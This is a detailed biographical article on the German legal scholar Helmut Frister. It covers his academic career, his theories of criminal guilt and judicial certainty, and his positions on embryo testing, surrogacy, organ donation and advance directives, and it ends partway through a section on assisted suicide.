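# Helmut Frister: criminal and medical law scholar and chair of the German Ethics Council

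## Education, the Düsseldorf chair and the medical law institute

Helmut Frister, born in West Berlin in December 1956, is a German scholar of criminal and medical law. He held the chair of criminal law and criminal procedure at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf from 1994 to 2023 and has directed the university's medical law institute since 1999. He has chaired the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) since its members elected him on 15 November 2024 (German Ethics Council, 2024). The council, established by a 2007 law, is an independent expert body that advises the German parliament and government on ethical questions.

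Frister became chair of the German Ethics Council late in his career, though the post is the obvious reason his views carry weight. By then he had written a student textbook on criminal law, which reached its tenth edition in 2023, and he sat on several commissions that deal with reproductive medicine, research on patients and organ donation. He had also advised the Bundestag, the German parliament, as an outside expert. His written statement on seriously ill people's access to drugs for suicide (Frister, 2019) carries the letterhead of his Düsseldorf chair, and he wrote it before joining the Council in 2020.

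In the German Ethics Council's profile *Helmut Frister*, he explains that a liberal constitutional state must keep its laws compatible with ethical standards, and that he has therefore "focused primarily on ethical issues in medical law". This description fits the second half of his career better than the first. The publications he selects for the same page include nothing on medicine from before 1999, when the institute opened. The early titles cover the criminal law topics of guilt, suspicion and proof.

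### Bonn, 1975 to 1993

Frister finished school in Kronberg im Taunus, near Frankfurt, and began studying law at the University of Bonn in the winter semester of 1975/76. Much of the detail about these years comes from a short biography by the Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association.

Anyone who wants to practise law in Germany has to pass two state examinations, the first at the end of university study and the second after the Referendariat, a period of practical training with courts, prosecutors, public authorities and law firms. The second examination qualifies them to work as a judge, prosecutor or attorney. Frister passed the first in 1980 before the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, trained at the Regional Court in Bonn, and passed the second in 1983 at the state examination office in Düsseldorf. He received his doctorate three years later.

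From 1980 to 1986, including throughout his practical training, Frister worked as a research assistant to Gerald Grünwald, who held a chair in criminal law and criminal procedure at Bonn. He stayed in the same law faculty until 1993, first as an assistant and then as a senior assistant. In 1999 he contributed an essay on the judge's personal certainty as a condition for conviction to the volume marking Grünwald's seventieth birthday.

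Frister received his doctorate in 1986 with a dissertation on the guilt principle (the rule that the state may punish people only if they are personally to blame, and no more severely than their blame warrants), the ban on punishing people on mere suspicion, and the presumption of innocence. The dissertation won Bonn University's prize for the best law dissertation of the year in 1987, according to the biography in *Zur Problematik der Freiverantwortlichkeit von Suizidentscheidungen in der Praxis* (2024), the programme of a Deutscher Ethikrat briefing for members of parliament. The Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot published it as a book in 1988.

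Early in 1993 Frister completed his Habilitation in criminal law and criminal procedure. This postdoctoral qualification traditionally makes a German scholar eligible for a professorship and normally requires a second major thesis. His dealt with the role of the will in criminal guilt, and Duncker & Humblot published that thesis too, in the same year.

### Dresden and the Düsseldorf chair

After his Habilitation, which qualifies a scholar for a professorship, Frister temporarily filled vacant chairs in Münster and Regensburg, as newly qualified scholars often do. His first professorship of his own was in criminal law at the university in Dresden.

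Sources disagree on when Frister became a professor in Dresden. The German Ethics Council's profile gives 1993, while the Bundesärztekammer has him starting there in the summer semester of 1994 and taking up the Düsseldorf chair in the winter semester of 1994/95. The later date fits the rest of the chronology better. German semesters start in April and October, so a Habilitation early in 1993 leaves two semesters before April 1994, one for each of his stand-in posts in Münster and Regensburg. If he started in Dresden in 1993, both posts would have to fit into little more than half a year. That isn't impossible, and an offer late in 1993 could explain the discrepancy. The Council's programme also gives 1993, but it comes from the same office as the profile and so adds little confirmation. Neither Council account mentions Münster or Regensburg.

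Frister was in Dresden for only one semester, if the date of summer 1994 is right. He spent the rest of his career in Düsseldorf, where he was dean of the law faculty from 2003 to 2005.

In 2007 he received the Reinhard and Emmi Heynen Prize. The spelling "Heynen", used by the Bundesärztekammer and the Council's own German programme of 2024, is very probably correct, though the Council's English profile has "Heinen". Although he had directed a medical law institute for eight years, the prize honoured in particular his research on the General Part of criminal law, meaning the rules that apply to all offences, such as those on intent, attempt and self-defence.

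Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf's *Juristische Fakultät*, the law faculty's part of the course catalogue for winter 2010/11, lists Frister as teaching a criminal law lecture and a practice class for third-semester students, a criminal procedure course for the fifth semester, and an advanced procedure course for students specialising in criminal law. His colleague Horst Schlehofer taught medical criminal law that winter. In winter 2023, according to the university's *Lehrprogramm WiSe2023* (2023), Frister taught both parts of the medical criminal law course and someone else taught the advanced procedure course. Two semesters thirteen years apart don't prove a trend, but they fit his own account of his interests.

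By that winter he no longer held the chair. Since 2023 Frister has been a senior professor, a retired professor who keeps agreed duties at the university. The faculty overview in Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Chair of Private Law and Intellectual Property Law* lists his senior professorship next to Schlehofer's under criminal law. Frister reports the senior professorship as his only professional activity in *Abfrage Interessenerklärung*, his declaration of interests for the Ethics Council. He declares no regular advisory work for public bodies, companies or interest groups. Besides his medical commissions, he lists seats on two university bodies, the commission for security-relevant research and the advisory board for tenure-track posts.

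### The Institute for Legal Issues in Medicine

The law faculty in Düsseldorf founded the Institute for Legal Issues in Medicine (Institut für Rechtsfragen der Medizin) on 13 April 1999. Dirk Olzen, a professor of private law and Frister's fellow director, described its early history in the yearbook of the Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf (2007). The faculty gave the institute the job of researching and teaching the legal problems of medicine, getting lawyers and doctors to talk to each other, and bringing the subject to a wider audience through publications, lectures and conferences.

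Wittgensteiner Kliniken AG, a company that ran rehabilitation and acute clinics, proposed the institute through its then chief executive, Hans-Herrmann Leimbach, and paid to set it up. Hans Lisken, a former Düsseldorf police president who had long taught at the faculty, made the introduction. The institute studies, among other things, the law that clinics work under.

In 2002 a second donor, Harry Radzyner, initiated an expansion of the institute, which took on more of the legal questions raised by new biotechnologies and began to work closely with the Radzyner Law School in Herzliya, Israel. In December 2005 the faculty council renamed the institute after Radzyner's wife Micheline, a paediatrician who had done her specialist training in Düsseldorf. The longer name seems not to have caught on, since the old one was back in the course catalogue by 2010/11 and Frister uses it too.

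Medical law spans two fields that German law faculties usually separate, since private law determines whether a doctor owes a patient damages and criminal law determines whether the same treatment amounts to bodily harm. The institute reflects this by having one director from each field. According to the Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf yearbook, Olzen was responsible for private law and Frister for criminal law. Olzen was managing director in winter 2010/11, and Frister had taken over that role by November 2022. A flyer from the Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf (2023) for an information evening in April 2023 lists Frister, Katharina Lugani and Olzen, by then emeritus, for the institute. It gives no titles, but Lugani has presumably succeeded Olzen on the private law side.

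Frister has remained director of the institute since retiring from the chair. On 25 March 2026 he spoke to notaries and doctors about advance directives, written statements of which treatments a person accepts or refuses if they later become unable to decide. The title page of his slides, *Ethische und strafrechtliche Herausforderungen der Patientenverfügung* (Frister, 2026), lists him as senior professor, director of the institute and chair of the Ethics Council.

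Frister and Olzen also wrote a handbook on the expert assessment of mental disorders with the psychiatrist Frank Schneider. It reached its fifth edition in 2024. Courts rely on such assessments to decide whether a defendant was criminally responsible or whether a person can manage their own affairs. The subject therefore needs a criminal lawyer, a private lawyer and a doctor, roughly the combination the institute's founders had in mind.

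The institute's main teaching programme is a part-time Master of Laws (LL.M.) in medical law, which the faculty planned to offer for the first time in winter 2007/08. According to Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf's *LL.M. Medizinrecht* (2025), it is the only medical law programme in Germany that admits only lawyers. Applicants need the first state examination and usually at least a year of relevant professional experience, and the programme takes at most 25 people. It lasts three semesters. The first two have classes on Friday evenings and Saturdays over 26 weekends, and the third is for seminar papers and a thesis. Three of the courses are on medical criminal law and one is on ethics in medicine. The others mostly cover what practising medical lawyers regularly need: liability, hospital law, health insurance, the professional rules for doctors, and the law on medicines and medical devices.

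### The conference and the people who trained with Frister

The institute also runs an annual conference on medical criminal law, the Düsseldorfer Medizinstrafrechtstag, with the medical law section of the German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein). The proceedings of the third conference appeared in 2013 and the thirteenth conference took place on 12 November 2022, which is consistent with one a year if the third was held in 2012.

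The programme of the *13. Düsseldorfer Medizinstrafrechtstag* (2022), run by the Institut für Rechtsfragen der Medizin, gives a fair idea of the field. Frister opened the day as managing director. The attorney David Herrmann reviewed recent decisions, and Jens Bülte of the University of Mannheim spoke on how the money laundering offence applies when doctors cheat on their bills or take bribes. The Munich law professor Andreas Spickhoff and Sabine Maur, president of the psychotherapists' chamber in Rhineland-Palatinate, discussed when adolescents can consent to treatment, he from the legal side and she from the psychological. The head of legal affairs at Düsseldorf University Hospital spoke about cyber-attacks on hospitals and surgeries from the victims' perspective, and a cybercrime prosecutor from Cologne from the investigators'. Another talk covered whether doctors commit a crime if they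 sell their patient base when giving up a practice.

Little of this concerns the questions of life and death that the Ethics Council mostly deals with. The conference serves practitioners, and specialist attorneys can count its five hours towards the fifteen hours of further training they must complete each year. Frister has also used it to address those larger questions. The proceedings of the third conference include his call for corrections to the law on embryo protection, and those of the twelfth include his essay on how to regulate assisted suicide.

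Among the scholars who trained with Frister, Michael Lindemann has the best-documented path. According to the CV in Bielefeld University's *Prof. Dr. Michael Lindemann*, he first worked at Frister's chair and the institute from 2002 to 2004, during his practical legal training, much as Frister had once worked for Grünwald. Lindemann took his doctorate in Bielefeld, so he was not Frister's doctoral student. He returned to the chair in 2008, after two years as an assistant to a judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, and completed his Habilitation in Düsseldorf in January 2012 in subjects including medical criminal law. He took a stand-in post in Augsburg that April and a professorship there in December.

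Lindemann has held a chair in Bielefeld since 2014. In February 2024 he also became head of the trust centre for transplantation medicine. This office of the German Medical Association, the statutory health insurers and the hospital federation takes reports of irregularities in organ donation and transplantation. Frister's staff in 2010/11 also included Andrea Konhäuser, Martin Hauschild and Richard Jansen. Jansen worked for both the chair and the institute.

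## His criminal law writings on guilt, proof and responsibility

German lawyers treat the guilt principle (Schuldprinzip), which ties punishment to personal blame, as a constitutional rule, although the constitution does not state it. In his books of 1988 and 1993 and a long essay of 1999, Frister examines where the principle comes from, what makes a person blameworthy, and how sure a judge has to be.

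### Punishment needs guilt

In his dissertation, *Schuldprinzip, Verbot der Verdachtsstrafe und Unschuldsvermutung als materielle Grundprinzipien des Strafrechts* (1988), Frister asked whether the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, contains the guilt principle, the ban on punishing people on mere suspicion and the presumption of innocence. He took the presumption of innocence to cover what the state does to people before a final conviction, such as detaining them or searching their homes.

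Frister argued that every interference with a basic right must at least pursue a legitimate social purpose, and that retribution for its own sake has none. He left open whether the constitution could make an exception for retribution, as the Federal Constitutional Court had in effect done, and remarked that nobody still defended a purely retributive theory. He therefore assumed that punishment serves social purposes, which makes the guilt principle harder to explain. A pure retributivist can say that an innocent person has earned no punishment, but someone who justifies punishment by its social purposes must explain why an innocent person should not be punished even if doing so would deter others.

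Frister examined the arguments that punishing an innocent person brings no benefit, that it does more harm than good, and that it expresses a moral censure the person does not deserve. His own answer, as set out in the chapter headings, starts from how a state can justify interfering with basic rights. An overriding public interest, which might justify a quarantine, cannot justify punishment. To punish someone, the state must be able to attribute the public interest behind the punishment to that person, and it can do so only if the person culpably broke the law.

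The ban on punishing suspicion follows from the guilt principle, and the presumption of innocence protects that ban during the proceedings. On Frister's reading, the presumption lets the authorities act on a suspicion but stops them from justifying their treatment of a suspect with reasons that hold only for punishment. Detaining a suspect so that the trial can take place may be lawful, but detaining one to deter others is not.

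He argued that several parts of the law of the 1980s fell short of these principles. He criticised the provision that lets prosecutors drop a case if the accused agrees to pay. He also criticised offences with conditions that require no guilt, such as the rule that makes getting drunk punishable if the drunk person then commits an offence. He found further defects in the length of pre-trial detention and the compensation of people whom the courts never convict.

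Frister argued that the guilt principle bars punishment exceeding the offender's guilt only if the principle is understood as a matter of compensatory justice. He also described a narrower reading, in which the principle only ensures that individuals can avoid punishment.

Critics saw a weakness in the ban on punishing suspicion. Because no court can rule out error, every sentence is ultimately a punishment on suspicion, as the legal scholar Stein put it in 1995. Frister first turned to the concept of guilt, then answered this objection in 1999.

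### Blame without free will

According to Willaschek's *Der Begriff der Willensfreiheit im deutschen Strafrecht*, guilt under the prevailing doctrine lies in how an offender formed the will to act, and offenders are to blame only if they could have formed a different will. This seems to make criminal law depend on free will.

Frister (1993), in *Die Struktur des "voluntativen Schuldelements"*, began from the doctrine that guilt requires the ability to see that an act is wrong and the ability to suppress the impulse to do it. The second ability is the "volitional element" of the title. Lawyers use it to explain why some mentally ill people are not responsible, and why the law excuses, for instance, someone who breaks it to escape a danger to life, since the pressure made it harder to obey.

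Frister took his view of free will from Kant. In their dealings, people have to treat each other as the source of their own actions. But anyone explaining an action assumes that it had a sufficient cause, because we cannot conceive in theory of an action without one. He argued that better psychology or brain research could not prove that someone's choice had no sufficient cause, since we cannot even imagine what finding would prove it.

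He concluded from this that if the ability to suppress an impulse is only another name for free will, a court cannot use it to tell who is responsible, and criminal law has to do without it.

Günther Jakobs, a criminal law theorist, had already proposed a way to attribute guilt without relying on free will. He based it on positive general prevention, the theory that punishment keeps people loyal to the norm. *Strafrecht I Straftheorien*, a lecture handout from Universität Bonn, distinguishes this from deterring potential offenders. For Jakobs, an offender is guilty to the extent that society needs a punishment to uphold the norm. This seems to remove any limit that protects the individual.

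Frister replied that the two camps face the same problem. He argued that punishment can uphold trust in the law only if it follows the rules by which people blame each other in ordinary life, so a preventive concept of guilt leads back to the rules that the traditional concept assumed. He rejected the idea that a court could disregard these rules and ask directly which verdict would best stabilise the norm, because a theory that allowed this would rest on a misunderstanding of prevention. Jakobs had to assess the thesis for the Bonn faculty, and Frister wrote in his preface that the subject made this task somewhat delicate for Jakobs.

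According to Frister, the everyday rules require the capacity to form one's will in a sufficiently differentiated way. This capacity depends on how a person's mind orders thoughts and feelings, and it can fail because experience is not differentiated enough or because its parts are not coherently connected. Either defect may exist from the start or develop later. Excuses have a different basis on this account. Someone who breaks the law in mortal danger is fully capable of self-determination, but the law excuses the act because, judged from that person's position, it would be unreasonable to demand obedience.

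Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently". Frister took the threshold from the way people already treat one another, and did not want courts to set it by asking how much self-control the law may demand of the accused. Ordinary practice may not be precise enough to decide the hard cases.

### One defendant under both tests

Criminal responsibility (Schuldfähigkeit) is the mental capacity a person must have had at the time of an act to be blamed for it. The German Criminal Code specifies only when this capacity is missing or reduced and otherwise presumes it, as Hefendehl (2023) explains to students in *Die Schuldfähigkeit*.

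In a hypothetical case, a man with a severe psychosis hears a voice ordering him to burn his neighbour's car. He knows that arson is a crime. He buys petrol, waits until dark and sets the car alight.

On the usual test, the court first asks whether the man's illness falls under one of the categories of mental disorder in the Code, which it does. He also saw that the act was wrong, so the remaining question is whether he could control himself. In August 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2024) described this control as the ability to follow the norm despite strong wishes and to inhibit motives that conflict with it. The court warned against confusing this ability with the ability to act rationally toward a goal, so the petrol and the waiting prove little. A psychiatrist describes how commanding such voices are, and the court decides whether the man could have resisted.

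Frister's objection applies here. The man gave in, and there was a sufficient cause for it, just as there is when a healthy arsonist sets a fire for the insurance money. If "could have resisted" means that the choice might have gone otherwise with all its causes unchanged, no evidence can show that one man could have resisted and the other could not.

Under the 1993 test, the court examines how the man's will came about. It asks whether he could weigh the command against his other wishes, his fear of prison and his view of his neighbour, and treat all of these as considerations of his own, or whether the voice stood apart from the rest of his mind, so that no weighing took place. A psychosis of this kind fits most naturally under Frister's heading of failed integration. If it had destroyed the man's capacity to weigh, he was not responsible. The court does not need the statutory list of disorders,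 because it examines this capacity directly.

Both approaches probably lead to the same verdict here. They can lead to different verdicts when a desire is very strong but the mind is sound, as with an intensely jealous man. Under the usual test, one could argue that the desire overpowered him. Frister holds that the strength of a motive does not in itself impair self-determination and at most raises the separate question of an excuse.

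The courts have not settled the matter. In February 2024 the BGH (2024) confirmed that judges must decide, as questions of law, whether a disorder falls under the Code and whether it removed insight or control. That ruling is equally consistent with Frister's test and with the view he rejects, that the answer depends on what the law may expect of people.

### How sure a judge has to be

Frister's 1999 essay defends a position of his teacher Gerald Grünwald and then goes beyond it. A Spanish translation by María de las Mercedes Galli and José R. Béguelin appeared as Frister (2011), *La certeza personal como presupuesto de la condena en el proceso penal*.

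German courts assess the evidence according to their free conviction, formed from the whole trial. The judge did not see the crime and has to infer what happened from what others report. Even physical evidence depends on such reports, since a trace proves something only if the judge believes the officer who says where it came from. An innocent explanation therefore always remains possible. Because of this, the prevailing doctrine requires both that the evidence make guilt highly probable "objectively" and that the judge be personally certain of it.

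Freund, Hoyer and Stein attacked the demand for certainty. They argued that since the risk of error never disappears, a judge can become certain only by overrating the evidence or repressing the doubt, and that whether this happens depends on temperament and time pressure. They wanted courts to state the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Hoyer calculated a minimum probability of guilt of 95.74% from the ratio between two maximum sentences in the Criminal Code, one of them for murder.

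Frister took the criticism seriously. He cited a Stuttgart court that had sentenced a woman to life for murdering her niece, although it had established no motive and had no other evidence pointing directly to her. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgment. Frister also declined to defend certainty on the grounds that it eases the judge's conscience or reassures the public. Both arguments would be cynical, he wrote, if certainty did not help to protect the innocent.

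Frister's own defence relies on knowledge that people cannot put into words. An experienced goalkeeper gauges the flight of a cross without doing any mathematics. A judge similarly takes in tone, gesture and expression, and compares them with a lifetime of hearing people tell the truth and lie. Very little of this appears in the written reasons, and the judge is not aware of all of it.

If that is right, nobody can calculate the risk of a wrongful conviction in a particular case or sort it into types of doubt. Frister illustrated the difficulty with a drink-driving trial. An apparently proper blood test shows a high alcohol level, but a credible doctor testifies that the accused has an intolerance and could not have survived that much alcohol. Laboratories rarely mix up samples, but here a mix-up is at least as likely as a correct result. A court can recognize this only by judging the evidence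 as a whole.

The argument also counts against the prevailing doctrine. Judges cannot set aside what they cannot put into words and then check whether guilt is still "objectively" probable, so their finding of high probability is also a personal judgment. Frister concluded that personal certainty is both necessary and sufficient for a conviction. In his view, a first impression is not enough, because judges must put their reasons into words as far as they can and may convict only if they are still certain afterwards.

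Frister answered the charge that no rational person could be certain by noting that people are certain of countless historical facts although they know they can err. In his view, only a concrete doubt about the particular defendant prevents a conviction. He argued that if temperament and haste affect certainty, they affect every estimate of probability just as much, so replacing certainty with high probability would lower the standard of proof without making judgments more objective.

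His case against numerical thresholds seems stronger than his case for certainty. The latter assumes that judges find certainty harder to reach as the real risk of error grows, yet the Stuttgart judges had been certain. He claimed only that the requirement is "probably" the best protection for the innocent, and he acknowledged the problem. He wrote that because nobody can fully inspect the grounds of a conviction, nobody can know whether it came from real insight or from prejudice, and every finding of guilt therefore suffers from a basic lack of legitimacy.

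Much of the essay is about how procedure can make up for this:

- Defendants need a broad right to challenge judges for bias, and as a rule several judges should decide together. Frister criticised a reform that restricted appeals against small fines imposed by a single judge. A bill then under discussion would have extended the restriction to fines of up to 90 daily rates, and in 1996 sentences of up to that level made up 79.8% of convictions under general criminal law.
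- A court may not refuse to hear evidence on the ground that it would change nothing, because judges cannot predict how evidence they have not seen would affect them. Nor can they reliably forget what they have seen. The law should therefore forbid collecting tainted evidence in the first place.
- Appeal judges who review a conviction should admit that they too are making a personal judgment. They should uphold it only if they think it more likely than not that they would have been convinced themselves, had they sat through the trial. They may overturn an acquittal only if the written account of the evidence alone convinces them of guilt.

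In *Testimonio único y principio de la duda*, the Argentine scholar Sancinetti (2013) examined the requirement of subjective conviction by asking whether a court may convict on the word of a single witness. A rule that one witness is never enough would be hard to reconcile with Frister's account. Frister accepted that a verdict fails if it violates logic or generally recognised experience, but he regarded fixed rules of proof as a return to the inquisition.

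### Later essays, the textbook and the psychiatric handbook

The German Ethics Council lists three later criminal law essays among his selected publications. "Überlegungen zu einem agnostischen Begriff der Schuldfähigkeit" (reflections on an agnostic concept of criminal responsibility) appeared in 2013 in a volume honouring Wolfgang Frisch. "Begehung und Unterlassung bei der Steuerung von Maschinen" (act and omission in the control of machines) appeared in 2010 in a volume honouring Erich Samson. That year he also published an article with Kreß and Korte on how criminal law justifies military force in missions abroad under a United Nations mandate.

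Students are more likely to know his textbook, *Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*. Its subtitle describes it as a study book, and the *Literaturübersicht*, a reading list for law students in Freiburg, includes it among works to read alongside lectures, a category separate from those for exam preparation and for solving cases in written assignments.

The handbook *Begutachtung psychischer Störungen*, on assessing mental disorders, has a wider readership. In *Zur Unterscheidung von Tat- und Rechtsfragen bei der Begutachtung der Schuldfähigkeit*, Lichtenthäler (2022) describes expert witnesses as giving courts the information they need without addressing questions of German law. Psychiatrists therefore have to understand the legal questions, and lawyers have to be able to read a psychiatric report. The 2006 edition, by Schneider, Frister and Olzen, included sample reports.

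The publisher says the fifth edition, by Schneider and two colleagues, is for doctors, psychologists, lawyers and anyone else who deals with such reports. It covers criminal responsibility and liability in private law, and already refers to ICD-11, the new international classification of diseases. It also reflects changes in the law, including new rules on legal guardianship, on treating children with variations of sex development, and on when courts may send offenders to an addiction clinic.

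## His positions on embryos, organ donation and the end of life

According to his German Ethics Council profile, Frister's work there focuses on patient autonomy, especially at the end of life, and the law on transplantation and reproductive medicine. He also helps to apply some of the law he writes about. His declaration of interests lists him as deputy chair of the commission that rules on embryo testing in North Rhine-Westphalia and head of a working group on transplantation at the German Medical Association. He also sits on the ethics committees of the regional medical association, the Düsseldorf medical faculty and the university hospital.

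### Testing embryos

Preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) means testing an embryo created by IVF for genetic defects before a doctor places it in the womb. The Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, at first had no rule on PGD. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a Berlin doctor who had tested embryos and then reported himself. In response, the Bundestag added a section on PGD to the Act the next year. PGD is now a crime with two exceptions. A doctor may test an embryo if a parent's genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease in the child, or to check for damage that would very probably end in miscarriage or stillbirth.

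The woman must first receive counselling, and an ethics commission has to approve the test. Each commission has eight members: four doctors, a lawyer, an ethicist, and one representative each for patients and disabled people. An application succeeds only if two thirds of the members find that it meets the conditions in the Act.

The Act does not define "serious", and this causes most of the difficulty. In a Bavarian case, a woman applied because her partner had the gene for myotonic dystrophy type 1, a muscle-wasting disease. Each child would have a 50% chance of inheriting it, so the risk was clearly high. But the classic form often begins only in adulthood, and some people have it much worse than others. The commission refused her application, and two Bavarian courts upheld the refusal, the second in March 2019.

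Late that year Frister published an article on the case law in a journal of medical criminal law. Its title translates as "First efforts by the administrative courts at a sound interpretation of the statutory rules on PGD". The title is polite, but "first efforts" suggests that he considered the courts' work unfinished.

In November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overruled both Bavarian courts and decided for the woman. It held that a commission has no discretion, so judges can fully review whether a disease is serious. In cases of doubt, the commission must also consider other burdens that the genetic condition places on the couple. The ruling makes seriousness a question of law, much as the criminal courts treat a defendant's responsibility, and leaves less power to bodies like the one Frister helps to chair.

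Opponents of PGD object to the exceptions themselves. When the Ethics Council debated the subject in 2011, nine years before Frister joined, eleven of its members wanted a complete ban. Opponents argue that the test sorts human lives by quality, and that an embryo has the same claim to protection in a dish as in the womb. Supporters reply that German law lets a woman end a pregnancy if continuing it would gravely endanger her physical or mental health. They think it is cruel to make a couple wait for a possible abortion when a test could have spared them.

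Other critics reject the commissions and would leave the decision to the couple and their doctor. By serving as deputy chair, Frister accepts at least that PGD can be right in some cases and takes part in a procedure that makes couples ask permission. He disagrees with supporters of a ban about whether anything can outweigh the embryo's claim, and with critics of the commissions about whether outsiders should judge how serious a disease is for a particular family.

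### Replacing the Embryo Protection Act

Frister had already called for "necessary corrections" to embryo protection in his 2013 essay. He put "Embryonenschutz" (embryo protection) in quotation marks in the title, presumably because he doubted that everything in the Act deserves the name.

Such a doubt can arise, for example, from a much-criticised rule in the Act that forbids doctors to fertilise more eggs than they intend to transfer in one cycle. The Act also caps the transfer at three embryos. In many other countries, doctors create several embryos, transfer the most promising one and freeze the rest. A German doctor who follows the rule strictly has few embryos to choose from and therefore has reason to transfer two or three at once. That raises the chance of twins or triplets, who are more often born too early.

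Frister later belonged to a group of doctors, lawyers and ethicists at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. The group wanted a new law on reproductive medicine. Reformers argued that the Act did not cover many newer techniques, ignored the variety of today's families, and often kept doctors from treating patients to the international standard, creating needless risks for mother and child. The Leopoldina and the Akademienunion called for up-to-date legislation in *Fortpflanzungsmedizin in Deutschland* (2019). They issued this opinion as institutions, so it may not reflect Frister's own view on every point.

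The Act also makes doctors liable to criminal penalties for any form of egg donation or surrogacy, as Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Reproduktive Selbstbestimmung und Fortpflanzungsmedizin neu denken* (2024) explains. In spring 2023 the government of the time appointed a working group to examine whether Germany could legalise egg donation and altruistic surrogacy, in which the surrogate carries the child without seeking profit. When it reported in April 2024, the group supported legalising egg donation and possibly allowing altruistic surrogacy within narrow limits, according to Deutsche Gesellschaft für Andrologie's *Kommission befürwortet Neuregelungen für die Reproduktionsmedizin* (2024). Two years later surrogacy was still illegal in Germany.

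### Surrogacy and the charge of double standards

In July 2026 Jens Spahn, who led the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, announced with his husband that a surrogate in the United States had given birth to their son. Spahn had supported Germany's ban on surrogacy as a member of his party. He resigned as parliamentary leader on 18 July after an outcry among Christian Democrats.

Three days later, in the Deutschlandfunk radio interview *Über Leihmutterschaften muss in der Gesellschaft neu diskutiert werden* (2026), Frister called for an open debate about surrogacy. He argued that without one, the problem would always remain under the surface. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Nach Spahn-Rückzug* (2026) quotes him weighing the unfulfilled wish for a child against the protection of the surrogate and the welfare of the child. He said this wish affects gay male couples and women who cannot carry a pregnancy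 for medical reasons. He denied that it was "a lifestyle problem" and said that for many people it is existential.

The Freiburg medical ethicist Giovanni Maio had made the opposing case a few days earlier, in Kathpress' *Medizinethiker*. He argued that surrogacy tends to reduce the mother to her function of carrying the child and so makes her an object. He saw a real danger of exploitation, and he asked whether it can be in a child's interest to come into being and grow up under such conditions. Frister also wants to protect the surrogate and the child, but he weighs their protection against the wish for a child, while Maio sees the danger in the practice itself. If Maio is right, a ban on payment would remove one motive for exploitation but would not resolve the basic objection.

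Some members of the Council also contradicted Frister's thoughts on allowing altruistic surrogacy, according to *Ethikrat streitet über Legalisierung von Leihmutterschaft* (2026), a news report from the same week. The public was also divided. A poll of 1,004 people, cited in Apotheke Adhoc's *Debatte um Leihmutterschaft*, found that 39% thought the ban was right, 41% thought it was wrong, and 21% gave no view.

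The headline of the radio interview mentioned Frister's complaint about double standards in reproductive medicine. In August, *Ethikratschef kritisiert Doppelmoral bei Fortpflanzungsmedizin* (2026) reported his criticism that society treats the options reproductive medicine offers in a partly contradictory way. Several features of German law could support this criticism. Sperm donation is legal, while a doctor who transfers a donated egg commits a crime. The Act punishes doctors for surrogacy but exempts the surrogate and the intended parents, and couples with enough money can go abroad. Defenders of the ban can answer that people evade many good laws by going abroad, and that carrying a child for nine months differs from donating sperm. These arguments are stronger for surrogacy than for egg donation.

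### Organ donation

In Germany, doctors may remove organs after death only if the donor agreed while alive or, where no decision is known, if the next of kin consent. On 24 September 2026, a cross-party group in the Bundestag began an attempt to introduce an opt-out rule, under which everyone is a donor unless they object. *Neuer Anlauf für Organspende per Widerspruchslösung* (n-tv, 2026) counts this as the third such attempt. Other members put forward a counter-proposal.

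Frister's main post in this field is in organ distribution. The German Medical Association's Standing Commission on Organ Transplantation drafts the guidelines that determine who gets onto a waiting list and who receives an organ first. Doctors would still need such criteria even if an opt-out rule increased the number of organs. Frister leads the commission's working group on the General Part, the rules common to all organs. He also sits on the federal advisory board of the foundation that coordinates organ donation in German hospitals.

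### Why an advance directive binds

Since 2009 the German Civil Code has required doctors to follow an adult's written advance directive if it fits the situation, whatever the stage of the illness. In his March 2026 lecture, Frister argued that this is justified because the right to decide about one's own body would be incomplete if people could not use it for periods when they are unable to decide. Parliament was thinking mainly of the end of life, but Frister pointed out that the idea also covers temporary incapacity, so a person with a recurring mental illness can decide while well how doctors should treat the next episode.

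Some critics object that personality constantly changes. In their view, the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive, and following it means letting one person decide for another. Frister replied that people experience themselves as the same person despite these changes and regard their earlier decisions as their own.

Another objection is that people can imagine a future illness but cannot feel in advance what living with it would be like, and that this feeling matters most in such decisions. Frister answered that every self-determined decision carries the risk of misjudging one's own future wishes. Nobody knows beforehand how having children or choosing an occupation will change their life, yet people want to make these decisions themselves. He conceded that the risk is especially high with an advance directive, because healthy people can hardly put themselves in the position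 of the gravely ill, and he wanted advisers always to point this out.

His reply about identity is most convincing for a patient who loses consciousness after an accident. Someone with advanced dementia may no longer recognise the earlier decision as their own, and may seem content with a life they described in the directive as unbearable. The comparison with occupations is also limited, because people who regret a career can usually still think about leaving it. Frister and his critics disagree about whether a decision made while competent remains binding in cases of advanced dementia.

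### What doctors risk

German courts treat even a successful operation as bodily harm unless the patient's consent or another ground justifies it. A doctor can therefore get into trouble by treating or by not treating, and both by ignoring a valid directive and by obeying an invalid one. Frister's slides go through the combinations:

| What the doctor does | Possible offence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
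| Gives treatment that a valid directive forbids | Bodily harm | The doctor must ignore the directive intentionally or negligently. A medical reason for prolonging life is no defence. |
| Withholds treatment that a valid directive asks for | Bodily harm or homicide by omission | The treatment must be medically indicated. Patients have no claim to treatment that no longer is. |
| Withholds treatment because an invalid directive refuses it | Bodily harm or homicide by omission | The doctor must know that the directive is invalid, or be negligent in not knowing. |
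| Gives treatment because an invalid directive asks for it | Bodily harm | The same fault is necessary, and consent by a guardian or holder of a power of attorney, or the patient's presumed consent, can justify the treatment. |

A doctor who makes an unavoidable mistake about a directive thus commits no crime, which is consistent with the guilt principle, the subject of Frister's dissertation. The table also shows why a nervous doctor might prefer to treat when in doubt, since only withholding treatment can lead to a homicide charge. But on Frister's account, keeping patients alive against a valid directive is also an offence if the doctor disregards it knowingly or carelessly.

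### Arranging assisted suicide in advance

In 2015 the Bundestag banned organised assistance with suicide, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck the ban down on 26 February 2020. It held that people have a right to a self-determined death, whether or not they are ill, and that this includes accepting help that someone freely offers. Nobody has to help, and killing a person at their own request remains a crime under section 216 of the Criminal Code.

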